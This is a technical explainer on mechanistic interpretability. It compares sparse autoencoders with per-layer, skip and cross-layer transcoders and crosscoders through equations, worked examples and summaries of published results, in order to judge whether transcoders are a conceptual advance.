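# Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders: conceptual advance or architectural variant?

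## What did sparse autoencoders explain, and what did they leave out?

Transcoders are wide, sparse neural networks that researchers train to imitate one component of a language model, the MLP layer, to trace how the model computes its outputs. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can contribute to many layers of the model instead of one. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which map the steps from a prompt to the word the model produces next. Both kinds of transcoder belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand, and both developed from an older tool in that field, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Whether they added a new idea or only changed the SAE's architecture depends on what the SAE could already explain and what it left out.

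### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Within one layer the update has two steps:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

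The first step is attention. Each attention head $h$ copies information from the current and earlier token positions to the current one. An attention pattern sets how much comes from each position, and a fixed matrix sets what the head copies. The second step is the MLP layer, which works on each position separately. It projects the vector up to a hidden layer of neurons, typically four times as wide as the residual stream, applies an activation function to each neuron, and projects the result back down. The simplest activation function, the ReLU, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

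*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers read from it and write to it through linear maps. Because the effect of a sum under a linear map is the sum of the effects, one can multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one to get the strength of the direct connection between them. These products, called virtual weights, are the same for every prompt. This analysis also applies to attention heads if one treats the attention pattern as fixed.

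Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with a framework that relies on linearity, which the activation function in MLP layers breaks. They therefore concentrated on attention-only toy models with at most two layers, and called the omission of MLP layers a major weakness. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Neurons, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

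Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand an MLP layer by studying its neurons one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

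The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A feature here is meant to be one interpretable concept or computational role, and it corresponds to a direction in activation space, not to a single neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more than two, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. But sparse features are seldom active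 together, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise.

That proves superposition can happen, but it doesn't measure how much of it happens in a production model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Researchers still disagree about how useful neurons are, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for exhausting what neurons can offer before turning to learned dictionaries.

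SAEs take superposition as their working assumption and try to undo it. An SAE is a wide network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. Let $x$ be the activation vector at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature $i$ is:

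$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

$W^{\text{enc}}_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads. The bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the point at which the feature switches on. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

$W^{\text{dec}}_i$ is the decoder vector, the direction the feature writes, and $b^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Training then minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

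$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\text{dec}}_i\| \,\right]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term also multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector. Otherwise, the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

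Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at Claude's middle layer, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many of the features were easy to interpret. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the SAE was trained only on text. Manipulating features could also change Claude's output. When the researchers held a feature for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum value, Claude lavished praise on a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses".

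These sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a real improvement over neurons, but they left up to 35% of the variance in activations unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

More training might narrow those gaps, but the loss itself creates another limitation. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input $x$, so the loss rewards a compact description of the model's state at one place. It doesn't depend on how the model arrived at that state or what the model does with it next. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for testing whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

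Successfully steering a model with a feature does not show that the model normally uses that feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates the question of whether a feature has a clear meaning, or is useful for control, from whether it belongs to a computation the original model performs. It describes a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit changed the model's answer as hoped, but through a route that the unedited model did not use. The edit direction combined two components. One correlated with a concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could change the output but was normally inactive.

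### The gap at the MLP layer

Interpretability researchers want features mainly as a means to finding circuits, the chains of interacting features that produce a behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, describes the team's programme as first finding the features and then describing how they interact. Bricken and colleagues likewise called decomposition just the beginning. They could do some basic circuit analysis straight away, but their transformer had only one layer. Ignoring normalisation, the path from an MLP neuron to the output scores in such a model is linear because it passes through no further MLP layers, whereas most paths in a deep model pass through several.

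If a researcher trains one SAE on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output, the two SAEs show which features are present before and after the layer for any token. They do not show how the layer turns the first set of features into the second. The layer's neurons do that computation, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an SAE feature is typically spread over a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

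An example with two neurons shows the problem. Suppose feature A, before the layer, affects feature B, after the layer, through two ReLU neurons. The path weight through each neuron is how strongly A's decoder vector drives the neuron, multiplied by how strongly the neuron's output drives B's encoder vector. A neuron passes on a small change in A only if it is on. If the path weights are +1.0 and −0.6, the effect of A on B, per unit of A's activity, is therefore 0, +1.0, −0.6 or +0.4, depending on which neurons are on.

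| Neuron with weight +1.0 | Neuron with weight −0.6 | Effect of A on B |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.4 |
| on | off | 1.0 |
| off | on | −0.6 |
| off | off | 0 |

The path weights are fixed, but which neurons are on depends on the whole vector entering the layer, and therefore on every other feature active at that token. So A excites B on some prompts, suppresses it on others, and has no effect on the rest. Measuring the connection on a single prompt gives one row of the table and no indication that the other three exist. Averaging over prompts doesn't solve this. If the four cases are equally common, the average is 0.2, which isn't the connection's strength on any prompt. Ten neurons on the path would allow up to 1,024 combinations of on and off. Many real models use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU, so the effect varies continuously.

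Dunefsky and colleagues state the same point in general form. A common way to score a connection multiplies the early feature's activation $z$ by the rate at which the later feature's activation $z'$ responds to it:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\left(\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the activation of the MLP layer in between. The factor $\partial y/\partial z$ depends on the input, so the score mixes a fact about this prompt with a fact about the model, and nobody can separate the two. The other standard method, causal patching, replaces the early feature's value, reruns the model and records how the later feature changes. This also describes the layer's behaviour on one input.

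Their example is a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one sentence shows that this feature helps to activate a later feature. It doesn't show whether an English surname would have done the same, or whether there are sentences in which the Polish-surname feature fires and the later feature stays inactive. The researcher could instead keep the neurons in the circuit and have exact, permanent weights, but the circuit would then be too large to read, and its parts would be the polysemantic units that SAEs were supposed to replace.

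This obstacle is most serious for general claims about a model. A measurement on a single prompt is the right kind of evidence for why the model gave a particular answer to that prompt, and researchers did trace circuits through SAE features in this way. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) distinguishes explanations of a specific example from global circuit analysis, which would let one reason about the model more broadly. It classes attribution graphs as explanations of a specific example.

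In response, Dunefsky and colleagues explored the transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They say it began as a variant of the SAE and differs from it only in the training objective. That could mean either that little was new or that the training objective was what needed to change.

### How to judge the step

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) classifies industrial innovations by how much they change a product's components and the links between them. For a maker of large ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning is radical because both the components and the links are new. A portable fan is architectural because the blade, motor and controls stay much the same but fit together differently. Replacing analog telephones with digital ones is modular because it changes a core component and keeps the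 layout. These distinctions are matters of degree, and an architectural innovation is not necessarily minor. Small copiers in the 1970s needed little new science, yet Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive one and lost half its market share in the meantime.

The scheme helps to sort a method's parts, but it is meant for products and the knowledge of the firms that make them. A research method also has a purpose, and it may reuse every component of its predecessor to answer a different question. Here, a new method is therefore a conceptual advance if it changes what is being explained or what counts as success, and an architectural variant if it changes the inputs, targets or wiring but keeps the same aim and tests of success.

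Four tests, devised for this discussion rather than taken from the literature, help to classify transcoders and cross-layer transcoders as a conceptual advance or an architectural variant. Only the first applies the definition directly. The other three concern how far the two methods departed from existing practice, but a conceptual advance can be easy to reach from existing practice.

1. Did the step change what researchers explain, or what they count as success? Better scores on the measures that SAE researchers already used would not be enough.
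2. Could someone have reached it by changing the settings of the old method? SAE researchers routinely vary the number of features, the sparsity penalty and the place in the model from which they take activations. Much hangs on whether the training target belongs on that list.
3. Did several groups reach it independently? If so, the step was probably within reach of anyone who knew the field. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since large ideas also occur to several people at once, and groups that read each other's drafts are not independent.
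4. Did the gains come from the idea or from scale? A fair comparison gives the old and new methods the same computing budget and a similar number of active features per token. A larger dictionary can otherwise pass for a better concept.

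## What does a transcoder do differently?

### One change in the loss

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE. In the form that Dunefsky and colleagues used, both compute their feature activations $z(x)$ and their output $\hat{y}(x)$ in the way already described:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

If $x$ is the vector entering an MLP layer, the two losses are

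$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{y}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

The penalty $\|z(x)\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations, without the weighting by decoder vector length that Anthropic's version includes. The SAE and transcoder losses differ only in the target of the first term. The SAE reconstructs its own input, while the transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output for that input. Researchers also often train SAEs on the layer's output. An SAE of that kind has the same target as the transcoder, and only the encoder's input differs.

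A transcoder can replace the MLP layer, whereas an SAE that encodes the layer's output can't run until the layer has run. The transcoder is itself a ReLU MLP, with far more hidden units than the original. These hidden units are its features, and only a few are active on any token. This design is now called a per-layer transcoder, because each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. It is still in use, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, traces circuits in the Qwen-3 language models through per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each.

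### Fixed weights between features

In a circuit of SAE features, the neurons of an MLP layer lie between one feature and the next. By contrast, a transcoder feature's encoder vector reads the layer's input, and its decoder vector writes to the layer's output. The direct path from an earlier transcoder feature to a later one therefore runs only through the residual stream, where layer outputs are simply added together.

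Take feature $i$ in an early layer, with decoder vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer, with encoder vector $e_j$. Before its ReLU, the value of feature $j$ is $e_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $x$ is the vector entering the later MLP layer. That vector is a sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model starts from), the outputs of the attention heads so far and the outputs of the earlier MLP layers. Because the dot product is linear, each component makes its own separate contribution. The early MLP layer contributes $e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x')$, where $x'$ is the vector entering that layer. If the transcoder imitates the layer well, its output can stand in for the layer's output, and that output is itself a sum over features:

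$$e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x') \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i(x')\,(d_i \cdot e_j) \;+\; e_j \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

The contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_i(x')}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{does not}}$$

Suppose the early feature's decoder vector is $(1, 0.5)$ and the later feature's encoder vector is $(0.8, -0.2)$. Their dot product is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, so the early feature adds 2.1 to the later feature when its activation is 3, and 0.7 when its activation is 1. The weight of 0.7 is the same on every prompt, whereas in the earlier two-neuron example the effect changed depending on which neurons were on. Here the prompt changes the effect only through the early feature's activation, which the researcher can read off directly.

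Each feature still has its own nonlinearity, a ReLU, so 2.1 is a contribution to the later feature's value before the ReLU, and the feature may not fire. If its bias is −1 and nothing else contributes, its activation is 1.1 in the first case and 0 in the second, where the total before the ReLU is −0.3. The model also rescales the residual stream before each MLP layer by a factor that varies from token to token. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this factor on the prompt and treat it as a constant. It multiplies all the direct contributions to a given feature equally, so it doesn't change their ranking.

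A researcher studying the Polish-surname feature can now answer the general question that patching could not. The dot products of the later feature's encoder vector with every earlier decoder vector show whether an English-surname feature would push it in the same direction, without a search for prompts that contain English surnames. These dot products measure only potential connections. In large dictionaries, many pairs of features have sizeable weights but never fire together, a problem covered in a later section.

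Neurons have fixed weights too, but the transcoder's promise is to provide them between units that are few enough and clear enough to read.

The same factorisation works through attention heads if one takes the attention pattern as given. Suppose a head copies information from token $s$ to token $t$ with attention weight $a$, and let $W_{OV}$ be the fixed matrix that determines what it copies. Feature $i$ at $s$ then contributes $a\, z_i\, (e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i)$ to feature $j$ at $t$. Only $a$ and $z_i$ depend on the prompt. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, compute the contributions of all earlier features and heads, keep the largest, and repeat on those. This method identifies the information a head moved but doesn't explain why the head attended to a particular token.

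A special case, called the de-embedding, gives a quick way to guess what a feature responds to. It is the list of dot products between the feature's encoder vector and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. It shows how strongly each token would directly activate the feature, and it can be computed without any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the highest-scoring tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature evidently responds to the endings of surnames, mostly Eastern European ones. De-embeddings are less informative for features deep in the model, whose inputs come mainly from other features and from attention.

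### What the first full study found

Other researchers had suggested the idea, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study it in detail. They trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT2-small and on two open Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each transcoder and SAE had 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream and was trained on 60 million tokens of web text.

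"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" first tests whether transcoder features are as easy to interpret as SAE features. A human rater looked at the text that most strongly activated each of 100 features, 50 drawn at random from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The features were shuffled so that the rater didn't know which network each one came from.

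| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The two networks were similar enough to compare fairly. The average number of features active per token, known as L0, was 44 for the transcoder and 48 for the SAE, and the model's prediction loss was almost the same with either one in place. The transcoder had 41 interpretable features and the SAE had 38, but with samples this small, that difference could easily be chance. There was a larger gap in the number of these features that seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, with 16 in the SAE and six in the transcoder. That would fit with a transcoder learning more about what the layer computes and less about which word is present, but the result comes from one layer of one model.

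The second comparison measured the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. For each of the three models, Dunefsky and colleagues trained several SAEs and transcoders with different sparsity penalties. They substituted each one's output for the MLP layer's output and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs in every model, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. But the researchers had limited computing power and used a single learning rate, which they had tuned on transcoders. They acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have beaten the transcoders. It is therefore safer to conclude only that transcoders did no worse than SAEs on the usual measures.

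Neither comparison tests the circuit analysis that motivated the work. To test that, the researchers took a random feature from the ninth layer of GPT2-small and tried to work out from its circuit what it responds to, without seeing any text that activates it. They could use anything computed from the weights, as well as activations on numbered prompts whose words were hidden.

One of these features responds to semicolons in academic citations. The strongest contributions from the current token came from first-layer features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. Attention heads carried contributions from earlier tokens. One early feature had years such as 1973 and 1967 at the top of its de-embedding, and another had the opening bracket. A third, in the seventh layer, had its strongest fixed connections to two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for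 English ones. The researchers guessed from the bracket, surnames, years and semicolon that the semicolon feature fires inside parenthetical citations. Its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Many of those examples have a comma between name and year, which the circuit analysis had not identified. To check whether this was an omission, the researchers tried the feature on a citation with the comma and without it. Its activation hardly changed (12.5 and 12.1), so the analysis had been right to leave the comma out. The test also showed a weakness, because when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activation fell by well over half, to about 4.9 in both cases.

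Across nine such studies, Dunefsky and colleagues counted five successes, two near-successes and two failures. In one near-success, they predicted that a feature would fire on past-tense synonyms of "catch", but it fires on "caught", mainly as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in all the earlier layers, the figures were 16.5 and 9.0, so most of this grammatical distinction was lost. In one failure, they took a feature for scientific subjects in general to be about biology. The researchers graded their own guesses, and nobody attempted the same features with SAEs, so the results show that the method is usable but not whether it works better than SAEs.

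Dunefsky and colleagues also tested a transcoder on a known circuit in GPT2-small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had traced much of this behavior to neurons in MLP layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit year, and ranked the layer's neurons and the transcoder's features by how much their activations varied across the prompts. They then kept only the top few neurons or features, set the rest to zero, and measured the total probability on later years minus the probability on the same or earlier years. When they kept fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and their role was easy to describe. Each fires on a range of years and raises the probability of the years that follow.

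Performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added. That feature raises the probability of all the years about equally, which doesn't help with the task. The paper shows the curve with and without it, and the transcoder looks much better without it. But the feature was identified only after the drop was seen, and someone using the method on an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know in advance which feature to discard. Even the complete transcoder didn't recover the full performance of the original layer.

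### Later comparisons with SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made the comparison with newer methods and far more data. They trained each network on 8 billion tokens and replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

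$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The extra path is there because a plain transcoder with 32 active features can respond to a small change in its input in at most 32 directions, while the MLP layer it imitates can respond in many more. A matrix that is always on can supply the missing directions, and the features no longer have to use capacity on the linear part of the layer's behaviour.

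To measure interpretability at scale, Paulo and colleagues had a language model explain each feature from examples, then tested whether a language model could use the explanation to predict where the feature fires. The table gives their "fuzzing" score, which measures whether the explanation picks out the right tokens, and the rise in the studied model's prediction loss with each network in place.

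| Model and active features | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip | Loss rise: SAE | Loss rise: transcoder | Loss rise: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

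This is a clearer win on interpretability than 41 against 38. The loss results contradict the earlier study, because plain transcoders did worse than SAEs in both settings where Paulo and colleagues report all three architectures. The different sparsity rule, the longer training or the choice of model could explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested their effects separately. The plain transcoder's loss also got worse when the number of active features doubled, which is odd and suggests that at least one of those runs went badly. Transcoders with a skip connection had better loss than SAEs, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted them partly because of these results.

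In a circuit, the skip path is another fixed matrix, so the weights between features remain independent of the prompt. Its drawback is that whatever passes through it bypasses the features and so has no label. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of that matrix to future work and ran no circuit experiments.

Transcoders and SAEs differed little in other tests. They did about equally well at picking out information for simple classification tasks, and both suffered from absorption, in which a specific feature such as "the token lion" stops a general one such as "starts with L" from firing where it should.

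Two studies from 2026 isolate the effect of the training target more cleanly. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders that had identical architectures and differed only in their training objective. They did this on the image generator FLUX.1, at three depths and for both text and image tokens. In all six settings, the transcoders were comparable to the SAEs or modestly better at the same sparsity. This result, from a very different kind of model, supports the cautious reading of the first study.

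Nobody knows the true features of a normal language model, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model whose units they did know. Its MLP layers have 8,192 neurons each, but only eight may be active on a token, so each layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer with the same number of features and the same sparsity. For every neuron, they then found the closest decoder vector and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

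The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.038, even though the SAE receives its target as input and a dictionary of exactly the right vectors was available to it. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reconstruct well using features that are geometrically convenient but play no role in the layer's computation, while a transcoder can't because it has to reproduce the layer's response to its inputs.

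This is the best evidence that the change of target matters in itself, though the setting favors the transcoder. The layer under study is already a wide network with a few active units, and using a transcoder assumes that every MLP layer has this structure underneath. The ranking held when the researchers varied the sparsity level and the sparsity rule, but the basic form stayed the same. The model is also tiny, with five layers, and was trained on children's stories. Even so, a similarity of 0.709 is some way short of recovering the neurons.

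### Neurons in disguise

The most serious challenge to transcoders is evidence that some of their features nearly duplicate the neurons they were supposed to replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. (Shabalin had also worked on the 2025 study that recommended transcoders over SAEs.) These neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they fire often. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They are rare in early layers.

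The remaining features look less reliable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, in most configurations most of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features. Enlarging the dictionary from about 32,000 features to a million raised the number of shared features only from 9,800 to 22,000. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately as they do. The neuron features alone also matched the layer's response to small changes in the input about as well as the whole transcoder did.

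The weight between two features is a dot product, which is constant across prompts once training has finished. But if a second training run would produce different features, it would also produce different weights. Where both features are copies of neurons, the weight between them is roughly one the model already had.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tried using the neurons directly. They kept only the most active ones on each token and passed the result through one trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B, this changed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, although it reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map's training directly rewarded accurate predictions, while a standard transcoder is trained only to reconstruct the layer's output.

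Transcoders kept some advantages over neurons. The researchers tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and for 75.6% of them the best transcoder feature had the phrase in its strongest example. For neurons the figure was close to zero. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but became noticeably harder to interpret over their full range. In a prompt about the colour red, transcoder features combined two to four ambiguous neurons into a cleaner "red" feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features. They also suggest that SAEs on MLP outputs may be the more promising basis for circuits, but they haven't tested this. Paulo and colleagues had advised researchers to move away from those SAEs.

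### Two readings of the same change

Dunefsky and colleagues describe transcoders in ways that support two readings. The first is that a transcoder is an SAE with a different training target. They write that transcoders and SAEs differ "only in their training objective", and they compare the two on the standard SAE measures of sparsity, accuracy and interpretability. Paulo and colleagues likewise write that transcoders "merely change the objective of the SAE", so they did not expect transcoders to fix absorption. On the shared measures, transcoders sometimes score better than SAEs, sometimes worse and often about the same.

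Dunefsky and colleagues claim that transcoders allow circuit analysis that SAEs cannot. To their knowledge, theirs was the only feature-level method that cleanly separated what an MLP layer does on one input from what it does in general. More features, a different penalty or better training would not give an SAE this property, because the layer's neurons would still lie between its features. A transcoder removes those neurons from the path by learning to predict the layer's output from its input, but every conclusion about the model then depends on how well the transcoder imitates the layer.

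## What do crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders add?

A per-layer transcoder gives features fixed connections across an MLP layer, but researchers still train a separate dictionary for each layer. If a model spreads one feature over several layers, each dictionary will find only a piece or a copy of it. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed a single dictionary for many layers, which they called a crosscoder. Anthropic published the work in October 2024 as a preliminary note, and the researchers asked readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting. The note describes the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) only briefly, as one of several kinds of crosscoder.

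### Pieces and copies

In ordinary superposition, a feature is a combination of neurons in one layer. Lindsey and colleagues argue that those neurons could also be in different layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. The MLP in layer 6 receives everything the MLP in layer 5 received, plus whatever layer 5 has added. If a computation takes only one step and its inputs are already in the residual stream by layer 5, half of its neurons could be in layer 5 and half in layer 6. Both halves add their outputs to the residual stream, so the two layers act almost like parallel parts of one wider layer. This arrangement would be natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. A dictionary for layer 5 alone would then capture only half of the feature, mixed with halves of others.

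The second problem arises even if a single layer computes the whole feature. Once a feature is in the residual stream, it can stay there for many layers, and an SAE at each of those layers will learn it again.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model in which features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onwards. The MLP layers at L+2 and L+3 combine them to form feature 3, and all three are still present at layer L+4. Per-layer SAEs need 13 features to describe this: five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three copies of feature 3. Most of the arrows in the resulting circuit show only that a feature causes itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would have three features, with one arrow from each of features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

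### One dictionary for many layers

Let $a^l(x)$ be the model's activations at layer $l$ for one token. The basic crosscoder computes a single set of feature activations from all the layers together, and then reconstructs each layer from that set:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^l(x) = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

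Each feature has one activation per token, but a separate encoder vector and decoder vector for every layer. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|a^l(x) - \hat{a}^l(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \|W^l_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors. An alternative is to join the decoder vectors into one long vector and use its length, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. For a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 in each of four layers, the sum is 4 and the joint length is 2. Four separate SAE features with decoder vectors of length 1 and the same activation would also give a sum of 4, so merging them into one crosscoder feature doesn't lower the penalty. Researchers can therefore compare the crosscoder's loss directly with the total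 loss of a set of SAEs. If the penalty uses the joint length instead, merging lowers it. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, but they note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features across the whole model.

Other versions of the crosscoder restrict which layers a feature reads and which it writes to. The SAE and the transcoder are special cases.

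| Method | A feature reads | A feature writes to |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | activations at one place | the same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder | the input to one MLP layer | that MLP layer's output |
| Acausal crosscoder | several layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| CLT | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

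The crosscoder equations reduce to those of the SAE when the sums include only one layer, and to those of the transcoder when there is one encoder at the input to an MLP layer and one decoder at its output. The basic crosscoder is acausal because its features can use late layers to reconstruct early ones, and the model never passes information in that direction. In the weakly causal version that Lindsey and colleagues tested, information flows only forwards, but a feature still reconstructs the layer it reads. The CLT is strictly causal because its features predict only what the model computes after the point where they read.

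A CLT differs from an SAE in more than its settings, although the two share a formula. SAEs and acausal crosscoders reconstruct activations that the model has already computed. A crosscoder can therefore remove the duplicates from a circuit diagram, but it doesn't explain what happens inside an MLP layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how features combine at MLP neurons in a small story-writing model, using an acausal crosscoder on 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers. It reports that the strongest feature at an MLP neuron supplied on average only 30% of the neuron's total input from features. Keeping only that feature at each neuron in one middle layer preserved about 10% of the reconstruction's performance. Most neurons were evidently responding to several features at once, which is also what made the effect of one SAE feature on another depend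 on the prompt.

### The October 2024 experiments

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. They used the same sparsity coefficient for both and rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally. For a given total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, so the layers must contain a good deal of redundant structure.

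Each crosscoder feature has vectors for all 18 layers, so it takes about 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE feature. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. If both trained for the same number of steps, these figures imply that the crosscoder matched the SAEs with about a ninth as many features, which was not enough of a reduction to offset the extra compute per feature.

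The crosscoder did much better against SAEs when Lindsey and colleagues counted active features over the whole model instead of layer by layer. Some of this advantage comes from the counting method, because a concept that persists through 18 layers can count 18 times with SAEs and once with a crosscoder. They acknowledge that one could in theory get the same result by grouping SAE features that fire together after training, but they expect this to be difficult in practice, partly because of randomness in separate SAE training runs.

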